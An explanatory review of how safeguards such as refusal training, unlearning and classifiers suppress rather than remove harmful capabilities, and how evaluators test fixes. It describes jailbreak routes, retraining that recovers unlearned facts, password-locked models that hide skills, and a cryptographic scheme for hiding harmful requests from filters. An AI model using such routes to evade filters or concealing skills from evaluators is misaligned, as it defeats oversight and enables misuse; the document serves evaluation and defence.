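# Elicitation versus capability: what an AI model can still do after one route to misuse is blocked

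## What a model can do and what a given prompt gets from it

In AI safety, *elicitation* is any method of getting a model to show a capability, such as a prompt, a set of tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model's *capability* at a task is the best performance that any such method can get from it within stated resources. A tester sees only the performance that the chosen method produced, which may be much worse. A model that answers a question badly, or refuses it, may answer well when someone words the question differently or lets the model work on it for longer. This gap makes capability hard to measure, and for harmful tasks it is also a safety problem. A developer who learns that a certain prompt gets dangerous help from a model will usually block that prompt and others like it, but the model may keep the ability to produce the same answer. How much safer the block makes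 the model depends on what other methods can still get from it.

### Weights, prompts and safeguards

The *weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The resulting base model holds a broad range of information, including any dangerous material the developers did not filter out. Developers then train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets or reward it for the outputs they want. This further training, called *fine-tuning*, also changes the weights.

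A *prompt* is what a user submits. The model computes its answer from the prompt and its weights, and doing so does not change the weights. Two people who word a request differently can therefore get very different answers from the same weights.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use of a model without removing the capability. In refusal training, developers train the model on examples of harmful requests answered with refusals, so that it learns to refuse similar requests. A *classifier* is a separate AI system that reads the model's incoming requests or outgoing answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Access rules limit who may use the model, and monitoring is used to detect misuse as it happens. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. The same weights can be used with different safeguards, as in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude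 Mythos 5.

How much a safeguard can do depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through whatever classifiers the developer has installed, and the developer can change them quickly. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, run them without the classifiers and retrain them, and the developer can't recall copies that have already been released. Refusal training is part of the downloaded weights, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects studies in which further training undid it cheaply, and this was cheapest where the weights were public.

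### Can, tends to, did

What a model can do, what it tends to do and how it responds to one prompt are three different things, and much confusion about safety fixes comes from inferring one from another.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it *tends* to do. Their battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, conformity and the habit of answering as an expert without the necessary information. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that researchers predict a model's performance better when they take its propensities into account. It gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will probably do worse at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. Refusal is also a propensity, so a model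 that refuses questions about dangerous pathogens may or may not know the answers.

A single prompt gives one observation of a model, under one set of conditions. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) provides a harmless example. It studied whether language models offer "non-causal" solutions to problems, meaning solutions that do not work by cause and effect. The models did not offer such solutions under ordinary prompting, but when the researchers asked for them outright, all three models produced them, in 80 to 87 percent of attempts. The researchers describe this check as exploratory, and it included only 30 attempts per model, so the percentages deserve little weight. The check still shows that the models could produce this content.

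As Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), two models can start with the same poor score on a task, one because it lacks the skill and the other because the test did not bring the skill out. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim only about the configuration tested.

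### Capability as a maximum

The definition of capability is easier to use as a formula. Write $W$ for the weights, $e$ for an elicitation method and $P(W, e)$ for the performance which that method gets from those weights on some task. Write $R$ for the resources available, such as time, money, skill, data and computing power, and $E(R)$ for all the methods that those resources allow. Then

$$C(W, R) = \max_{e \in E(R)} P(W, e).$$

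A single test result is one value of $P$. A tendency is roughly an average of $P$ over the ways people ordinarily use the model. Capability is the largest value of $P$ over all methods, including ones nobody has tried.

$C$ is at least as high as the best result an evaluator gets from trying some of the methods, and it may be higher. Che, Casper and colleagues make this point in *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning* about the usual practice of searching for inputs that bring out harmful behaviour, where the worst behaviour found is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what better elicitation would have shown. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) represents the same idea geometrically, with observed behaviour as an inner region that better elicitation enlarges.

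Now suppose a developer blocks a set of methods $B$. What remains is the maximum over the methods outside it:

$$\max_{e \in E(R),\; e \notin B} P(W, e).$$

When the task is harmful and $R$ is what a particular attacker has, the *ceiling* is the most harmful performance that attacker could get from the weights with no safeguards in place. The *reachable level* is the most harmful performance the same attacker can get with the deployed safeguards in place. The reachable level can never exceed the ceiling, and a safeguard is useful to the extent that it keeps the reachable level below the ceiling.

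Suppose, with invented numbers, that five methods score 82, 80, 79, 40 and 10 out of 100 on some harmful task, so the ceiling is 82. If the developer completely blocks the best method, the attacker can switch to the next one and still reach 80. If real damage requires a score of 60, the attacker can still do it. Blocking the second method as well lowers the reachable score to 79. The score falls below the threshold, to 40, only when the top three methods are all blocked.

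If the list were 82, 40 and 10 instead, blocking the best method would stop the attacker, because the reachable level would fall from 82 to 40, well under the damage line. The fix would be worthwhile even though the weights would be unchanged and the model would still have the capability, with a ceiling of 82.

The two cases differ in the gap between the best blocked method and the best unblocked one. That gap depends on the particular model, task and block, so it has to be measured and can't be derived from the formula.

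### The argument, premise by premise

The case for thinking that a blocked prompt leaves the danger in place runs as follows.

1. The competence that produced the harmful answer is in the weights.
2. The block acts on access to that competence and does not remove it.
3. Other routes to the competence exist, outside the block and within the attacker's means, and they work nearly as well.
4. So the ceiling stays where it was, and the reachable level stays close to it.

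Half of the conclusion, that no safeguard lowers the ceiling, is true by definition, because the ceiling is what the attacker could get without the safeguards. The other half, about the reachable level, is the worrying one, and it depends on the claim about other routes.

A classifier or an access rule by definition blocks only access to a capability, because it is separate from the model's weights. Refusal training changes the weights, so it could in principle destroy the capability, and evidence is needed to tell whether it has. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *suppressing* a capability from *removing* it, and argues from the evidence that training on demonstrations of good behaviour or on human preferences mostly suppresses. That finding covers the methods studied so far and creates only a presumption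 about the next one. A developer's statement that "we have retrained the model" therefore doesn't establish whether the capability was suppressed or removed.

A claim that the competence is in the model's weights also needs evidence, though often not much. If a model reliably does a task without tools, it has the competence in any sense that matters here. A single alarming answer is weaker evidence, because the user may have supplied most of the substance in the prompt, a search tool may have found it, or the model may have been right by luck. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that two models can produce identical outputs through very different internal computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. A model that used a shortcut may fail a slightly different version of the task even with no safeguard in place.

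The argument depends on other good routes existing, which is an empirical claim. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half of the time, which is evidence that other routes often exist. However, this figure doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether a model resembles the list that begins 82, 80 or the one that begins 82, 40. Ordinary language offers many ways to ask for the same thing, and all of them draw on the same weights, which makes near-equal alternatives more likely. But a good classifier responds to what a request is about more than to its wording, so one block may remove the methods at 82, 80 and 79 together.

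### Why a ceiling needs an attacker

The weights only roughly set the ceiling on what a model can do, because attackers can add resources of their own. A model with web access can report facts that its weights never held. Developers also build *scaffolding*, software that lets a model plan, use tools and keep track of a long task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the pre-training stage and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from size alone. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method made much more difference on certain multi-step tasks than the model version. The ceiling of a fixed set of weights can therefore rise after release as the tools around them improve.

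Computing time has a similar effect. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines what a model can solve relative to a computing budget. It separates tasks where the chance of a correct answer is effectively zero, tasks where it exceeds a chosen threshold of reliability, and tasks in between, which the model solves occasionally. The number of attempts matters a great deal for this middle group. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^k$. When $p$ is 5 percent, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 92 percent. The attacker still has to recognise a correct answer, which for a difficult technical task may require expertise the attacker lacks. Real attempts are also seldom independent, and a developer who monitors a hosted model can close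 an account long before the fiftieth attempt.

Of all the resources an attacker might have, further training makes a model's ceiling hardest to define. Donoway and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning that *elicits* a skill already latent in the model from fine-tuning that *teaches* a new one. Eliciting may take so little data and computing that people with limited means can do it, while teaching takes more, in amounts that are easier to predict. But an attacker with unlimited resources could teach almost any model almost anything, or train a new one from scratch, so the ceiling would be about the same for every model and useless for judging any of them. A ceiling therefore has to be defined for an attacker with stated resources, such as a novice with a laptop and a weekend or a state laboratory with a year.

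Stating them also shows where the case for safeguards fits into the formula. Suppose that, of the five invented methods, those scoring 80 and 79 each take an expert several weeks, while the one scoring 82 takes anybody an afternoon. Blocking the easy method lowers the expert's reachable level only from 82 to 80. The same block stops someone with only an afternoon to spare, whose level falls to 40 because the other good methods were never in that person's $E(R)$. Siddiqui and colleagues defend imperfect measures on this ground. They argue that making elicitation harder is a worthwhile security goal in itself because most realistic attackers have limited resources, even if a determined one with full access to the weights would still succeed.

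Their defence is strongest for hosted models, where the safeguards stay between the attacker and the weights. Once the weights are public, an attacker who can retrain them can remove the safeguards and get closer to the most the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, as well as the behaviour of the released version.

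## Testing whether a fix removed the capability or only one way to reach it

After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer makes a fix and checks that the reported prompt no longer works, but this covers only one prompt. An evaluator can learn more by rewording the request, setting other tasks that need the same knowledge, and training the model a little further before asking again. A fix passes one of these tests if the harmful result does not return. A failure is more conclusive than a pass, because a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

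### Three tests of increasing strength

Rewording the prompt is the simplest test, and some fixes fail it even when the developer trained the model to remove the knowledge altogether, which is called *unlearning*. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite an earlier study that recovered supposedly unlearned facts with methods as simple as changing the format of the questions. A fix that fails this way covered some phrasings and left the knowledge in place. Passing shows that the fix works beyond the reported prompt, which matters for a hosted model because its users control little besides the wording. But a model can also pass because its refusal training generalises well, with the knowledge still there, and wordings nobody tried may still get through. Deeb and Roger mention one unlearned model that withstood many automated attacks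 but failed against handwritten ones.

A stronger test is a task that requires the knowledge without asking for it directly. If a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, an evaluator could ask how old the organisation was in 1960. A model that answers "twelve" still has the date, even if it declines to state it directly. Such tasks catch fixes that depend on a topic's usual vocabulary or on one type of answer. They work best when the answer is hard to guess and the task looks harmless, since a refusal is then less likely to hide the result. If the model answers correctly, the knowledge is still in the weights and the model can reason with it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the fix may have removed the knowledge, suppressed the whole topic or damaged the model. Ordinary questions on neighbouring subjects can help, because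 a model that now fails those too has probably lost more than the developer intended.

Brief further training is the strongest of the three tests. The evaluator trains the fixed model on a modest number of examples and then repeats the questions. Training can undo a habit of refusing that rewording the request may not get past, so it can expose knowledge that the other tests miss. If the skill returns after very little training, the fix probably never removed it, and anyone able to retrain the weights can recover it. If the skill doesn't return, that is better evidence of removal than a pass on either of the other tests, though it still depends on how hard the evaluator tried to recover it. Deeb and Roger tested one method designed to resist retraining and recovered the knowledge after a wide search over training settings.

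A fix that fails the retraining test may still be good. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removing information, because a model could in principle resist every jailbreak with the information still in its weights. They prefer removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and people tend to overestimate it. Failing the test matters most for an open-weight model, because an attacker can retrain it as the evaluator did.

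### Was the skill hidden or newly taught?

One weakness of retraining as a test is that it can also teach a model a new skill. Suppose a model scores 10 percent on a dangerous task after a fix and 70 percent after training on a thousand examples. An evaluator can't tell from these scores alone whether the fix hid the skill and training uncovered it, or the fix removed the skill and training taught it again.

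Comparing the fixed model with a control that never learned the capability can show whether the fix removed the capability or only one way to reach it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to write simple stories with features such as a plot twist, then trained those models further to stop writing twists. They also trained a control model on data without any twists. They then trained all the models to write twists and counted how many of the stories had one. The table compares the control with a model trained with one of their three procedures for suppressing twists.

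| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models wrote twists in 12 percent of their stories at the start and in most of them by the end, so an evaluator who looked only at those two points could not have told the models apart. But the model that could once write twists improved faster and was well ahead after 30 steps. The percentages are noisy (another procedure produced 31, 88, 50 and 75 percent at the same four points), so the ordering is more reliable than the exact values.

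Evaluators of large models seldom have such a control, because they would have to pre-train a second model without the dangerous material. Deeb and Roger see this as the main problem with tests that measure how quickly a skill returns, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether 300 steps is fast or slow.

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the training had to add. Just before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records its *loss* on that example, which is the number of bits by which the right answer surprises it. The *excess description length* (EDL) adds up how far those losses exceed the loss of the finished model:

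$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L_{\text{final}} \right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model has trained on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

Some invented numbers show how this could separate the two cases. Suppose training uses 1,000 examples and the loss falls from 2 bits to 0.2. If the whole drop comes in the first ten examples, the EDL is at most 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000, the EDL is about 900 bits. Both models start and end with the same loss, but the first needed very little from the training data, which suggests it already had the skill. The measure needs careful interpretation because it depends on the training algorithm and because some of the early improvement may come from learning the format of the answers. The paper develops the measure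 through proofs and toy models and leaves measurements on real systems to a companion paper.

Knowing what type of training the evaluator used doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, if the demonstrations are good enough. Training by reward may only make already accessible behaviour more likely when it has to keep the model close to its starting point.

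### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by choosing training examples that can't teach the facts they test. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning carry no information about it. For example, if the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had lost the date should have the same weights after unlearning, apart from chance variation in training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the correct answer $Y$ must be zero: $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, where $\theta$ is the original weights and $U$ is the unlearning process.

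Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so they estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another. One of their sets has 785 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, which they got by cutting overlapping and skill-based questions from a benchmark of 3,260.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all the facts, and check that the model still performs well on other material.
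3. Divide the facts into five groups of 157 and retrain the model on four of them, 628 facts in all.
4. Ask about the 157 facts in the remaining group, which the retraining left out.
5. Give the original model, which never went through unlearning, the same retraining and the same questions, and compare the scores.

If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining the model on 628 of them could not bring back the other 157. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out when Pac-Man came out. But retraining could undo a general tendency to avoid or garble answers of this type, and any facts still in the weights would then reappear. Correct answers about the 157 held-out facts therefore show that unlearning had hidden those facts rather than removed them.

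Deeb and Roger report the result as a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's performance elsewhere by no more than 5 percent.

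Suppose, for illustration, that the original model gets 120 of the 157 held-out questions right. A recovery rate of 88 percent would then mean about 106 correct answers from the unlearned model. The questions have four options, so a model that had lost every fact would still get about 39 right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 33 percent. The baseline for a recovery rate is therefore guessing, not zero. After subtracting those 39 answers from both scores, the unlearned model has kept 67 of 81 correct answers, or 83 percent. Sampling error doesn't change this result much. Deeb and Roger ran the test on two different held-out groups and put the uncertainty in each accuracy at no more than about 5.5 percentage points.

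The test could mislead if retraining taught the model the held-out facts, or if it failed to recover facts that were still present. The researchers checked both possibilities with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays was retrained on some of them and reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on the rest, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the retraining taught it very little about the held-out birthdays. For the second check, they trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until it got 98 percent right, then ran the unlearning only on the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining brought it back to 83 percent.

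The birthdays also gave the one clear case of a fix passing the test. In an early version of the study, retraining recovered this information too, but after a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. Once they removed the duplicates, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 percent, roughly what guessing would produce. The third still had a high recovery rate. However, the model had learned these birthdays in a later round of fine-tuning, while most dangerous knowledge comes from pre-training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are stored less deeply and are easier to erase. A developer who demonstrates a deletion method on planted facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on dangerous knowledge from pre-training. Deeb and Roger tried only one set of planted facts, so their explanation remains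 a guess.

Retraining on some facts helps recover others only if the unlearning method hid them all in a similar way. If it hid each fact in a different part of the network, the model might also pass the test while still containing every fact.

### Models with a deliberately hidden skill

The held-out test works for facts but does not extend easily to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which is hard to divide into independent pieces. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) instead hid a skill themselves, so that they knew it was there, and then measured how much of it further training could recover.

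The researchers trained each *password-locked model* to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one otherwise. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as badly as a model with 1 billion until it received the password. The researchers used the score with the password to measure how much capability there was to recover. They used five tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence.

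On tasks with long written answers, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so this recovery is good evidence that the model had the skill all along.

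The recovery also spread to problems unlike those in the demonstrations. Training on one area of maths, or one level of difficulty, restored performance on the rest. Training on one group of exam subjects improved performance on the others by varying amounts. In a model locked on both coding and maths, demonstrations from one improved performance on the other. Much of this held even when each area had its own password, although those models were less thoroughly locked initially. A test on one dangerous topic can therefore provide some evidence about others that the same fix suppressed.

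In some cases elicitation fell short although the skill was certainly there:

- On explaining mistakes in code, training on the reference explanations never brought the model up to its performance with the password. Training on the strong model's own explanations did much better, so the locked model probably had trouble imitating the reference ones.
- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its own hidden level, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap.
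- Where good demonstrations were lacking, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model's visible performance was so poor that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

The result with the weaker teacher bears on whether a skill was hidden or taught. A model can hardly learn from its teacher what the teacher doesn't know, so any skill beyond the teacher's level was probably already in the model's weights. But these failures give evaluators a reason to be cautious when a fix passes the test. If the model is better than the experts available to write demonstrations, the evaluator may have only weak demonstrations, and the skill may stay hidden for that reason alone.

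Password-locked models are also an artificial case, and probably an easy one. Greenblatt and colleagues specifically trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, so it may have been easier to recover than a naturally hidden skill would be. Researchers still use such models to test elicitation methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) does so without the password, because an evaluator who had it would not need elicitation. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that further training recovers the hidden skill in password-locked models. They also built a test model that partly resisted this training, even though its private reasoning still contained the answers it withheld. A skill can therefore stay hidden through a round of retraining, so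 passing even the strongest of the three tests does not prove that a fix removed the capability.

### Safety training as a layer over existing skills

One explanation for these fast recoveries is that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer on top of a model's existing skills and leaves the skills alone. Jain and colleagues call this layer a "wrapper", and they looked for it in models simple enough to inspect. In one experiment, they trained a model to count the letter *a* in a string, then trained it to count *b* instead, using strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model seems to have kept counting *a* and added one, which gave the right answer for these strings. The researchers could still read the number of *a*'s from its internal activity, and switching off between 5 and 15 neurons brought back much of the old behaviour. Models retrained on the original task also learned it faster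 than a comparison model that started without it.

Fine-tuning sometimes weakened the old skill. When the researchers used a larger learning rate and the model had seen little of the new task in pre-training, they could read less of the original count from its internal activity. They conclude that fine-tuning *rarely* changes the underlying capabilities. Their evidence comes from counting tasks and very small story-writing models, so applying this conclusion to refusal training in a large commercial system is an extrapolation. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly conclude that training on demonstrations or preferences mostly suppresses capabilities.

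Greenblatt and colleagues worried that their locked models were easy to unlock only because they had added the lock by fine-tuning, so they trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, that had the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, though the total was still small. How hard it is to recover a suppressed capability seems to depend partly on when in training the developer suppresses it.

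Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless material and measured safety as training went on. They report in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the models generally became less safe in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, the two larger models gave harmful answers about as often as before the fine-tuning, and only the smallest was worse on average. The researchers say it is not yet clear why the models recovered, but the results count against assuming that every additional round of training weakens a model's safeguards. The study measured how often the models gave harmful answers, so its results are compatible with the idea that their underlying skills never changed.

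### When a good safety score comes from a damaged model

An evaluator can mistake a capability that a fix has hidden for one it has removed, and can also mistake damage to the model for safety. A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph gives no useful help with any request, harmful or not, so its low rate of harmful answers is no evidence that a safeguard works.

Damage can also distort a model's safety score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues put 1,840 unsafe questions to their models. Two of their training sets called for only a multiple-choice letter or a yes or no, and models trained on these sets often answered the safety questions with a single letter. Such answers can't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard, the Meta classifier the researchers used as a judge, labelled many of them unsafe. Qwen-3-4b, a small open-weight model, had a harmful-answer rate of 27 percent before fine-tuning.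 After training on multiple-choice science questions, the version that did best on those questions had a rate of 49 percent. The researchers conclude that the classifier mistakes a lack of capability for a lack of safety when it judges incoherent answers like these. A judge that looked only for usable harmful content could have made the opposite mistake and reported an improvement in safety.

Damaging a model doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, either. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of one unlearning method until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25 percent. The model also did badly on the historical dates they wanted it to forget, so it might have seemed to have lost them. After retraining, its accuracy on held-out dates was high again.

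Results also depend on what is counted and which benchmark is used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models generally complied with unsafe requests more often than they gave harmful answers. A model can respond safely to a dangerous question without refusing, for example by giving a warning and some general information. After training on maths problems, one model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another.

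An evaluator can avoid many of these confusions by sorting the answers instead of reporting a single rate. A correct and usable answer means the fix has failed. A refusal is almost no evidence about capability. A fluent but wrong answer is some evidence of inability, provided the model still does well on equally hard questions about related subjects. An incoherent answer suggests damage, and the evaluator should then test the model's general performance before drawing any conclusion about safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting *perplexity* alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and high values usually indicate incoherent writing. For models trained to give very short answers, they also suggest recasting the safety questions in that format, so that the test fairly reflects what the model would do.

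## Estimating how many other phrasings remain, and what blocking some of them achieves

Even careful testing covers only the wordings and tasks that somebody thought of. A developer deciding whether a fix is good enough also has to judge the untried ones, and there are too many to check. Theorists have proved that certain kinds of filter can't catch every harmful request. Their proofs don't establish how hard a particular product is to misuse, and tests in 2026 found very large differences between products.

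### Why nobody can list the harmful requests

One request can take an enormous number of forms. If ten words in a sentence each have three good substitutes, the sentence has 4¹⁰ versions, or about a million, before anyone changes its structure or translates it. A safeguard that recognises one of these versions will probably recognise nearly all the others, so only the versions it handles differently matter much. Nobody can count those in advance.

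A user can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the non-profit FAR.AI, therefore recommends filters that consider the whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. Neither measure covers the parts of a task that the user takes to another company's model.

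Sometimes the text of a request doesn't settle whether it is harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of research into a treatment that requires scientists to make the dangerous compounds behind the disease, where a scientist and a poisoner could send the same request. Timm and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked experts to review test questions that stated no intent. The experts agreed less about the questions on chemistry and explosives, and noted that such questions can more easily have a legitimate use. Developers partly address this by checking who is asking. OpenAI, for example, has programmes that give vetted biologists and security researchers answers it withholds from the public.

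An early statement of the wider problem came in an online discussion soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. One commenter asked why training a chatbot to censor itself seemed to work less well than teaching a person to do so. Another answered that a patch trained against the usual way of asking may not take effect when the request has an unusual form, and called this "good old Nearest Unblocked Neighbor". The name comes from an older worry in AI safety, that a system barred from one strategy will pick the most similar one still open to it. With a chatbot, a human searches for the unblocked alternative. A third commenter doubted the comparison with people, who are also bad at keeping secrets and rarely face so many determined attempts to get past them.

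The comment was a guess about how patches work, unsupported by measurements. It also assumes that the nearest unblocked request is close enough to be useful to the attacker, which depends on the gap between the best blocked method and the best one left open.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that checks each prompt before the model receives it. The filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything, and it must run much faster than the model. The researchers consider the speed requirement realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

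They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which every such filter fails. The harmful prompts get dangerous output from the model, and the filters can't tell them from the innocent ones.

The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The standard puzzle asks for

$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

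which means squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, the remainders run 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 has a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle the two primes are too large for anyone else to find, and solvers who don't know them are believed to have no choice but to do all the squaring.

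In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, locks the key in such a puzzle, and hides both in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and reads the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Making the filter stricter wouldn't help, because it can't distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones. If it blocked 30 percent of the innocent prompts, it would block about 30 percent of the harmful ones.

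Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof to search its prompts for puzzles, which no ordinary chatbot does, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than 60 million dollars. Still, they prove only that some model defeats every fast filter, which is a much weaker result than proving it for all models.

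Ball and colleagues also prove versions for stronger filters, but in these the model has to cooperate with the attacker through a cryptographic key. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise. As the researchers note, a filter for answers is trivial to build if harmful ones are easy to spot. The theorem is therefore more relevant to, say, a business plan with hidden bad consequences than to working instructions for a known weapon.

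From these results they conclude that filters outside the model can't provide safety. But some newer safeguards are not fully outside it. OpenAI added *activation classifiers* to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its July 2026 release. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can interrupt the answer. Because they use the model's own computation, they don't fit the theorem's assumption about filters. The proof therefore doesn't show that they must fail, though this doesn't prove that they work.

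Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, deal with training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Let $\alpha$ be the initial weight of the bad part, and suppose a prompt contains text that is $\lambda$ times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. After the prompt, the bad part has weight

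$$\frac{\alpha \lambda}{\alpha \lambda + (1 - \alpha)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a thousand and each sentence of the prompt doubles $\lambda$. After ten sentences, $\lambda$ is 1,024 and the bad part has a weight of about 51 percent. If training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, so that $\alpha$ is one in a million, ten more sentences bring the weight back to about 51 percent. In this model, training that makes a behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to bring it back.

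The result depends on how well the mixture describes a real model, and on whether suitable text keeps favouring the bad part as the prompt gets longer. If $\alpha$ is zero, the argument fails. The theorem also applies to a model without classifiers or account checks. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would take to find it.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no algorithm can correctly censor text by its meaning in every case. For instance, a model can write computer programs, and computer scientists have long known that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do. They also argue that a censor who checks each answer separately can't stop a user from combining permitted answers into something forbidden.

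Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit and still catches a lot of malware. The limit rules out a censor that classifies every text correctly, but a censor can make fewer errors of one type by accepting more of the other. A developer worried about dangerous programs could block any that the censor can't confirm to be safe, though this would also block many useful ones.

None of the three results includes a probability, a price or a number of hours for attacking a real product. An attacker has to find a prompt that works on the deployed system before running out of money, patience or accounts, and only measurements can show how hard that is.

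### How safeguards cover prompts nobody listed

A developer doesn't need to list harmful requests if the safeguard learns what they have in common. OpenAI tested this for biology on prompts it had kept out of training. On severe cases, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided an unsafe answer 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5. It also answered 98.9 percent of harmless requests, up from 91.7 percent. These scores exclude a separate monitoring system, which flagged 94.8 percent of the cases in a difficult biology test set and 80.6 percent in a cybersecurity one.

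If the model and the monitor failed independently, about 0.3 percent of severe biology requests (5.7 percent of 5.2 percent) would get past both. The real figure is unknown, since the two scores come from different test sets and a confusing request may well cause both to fail. OpenAI trains the two separately to make such shared failures less likely.

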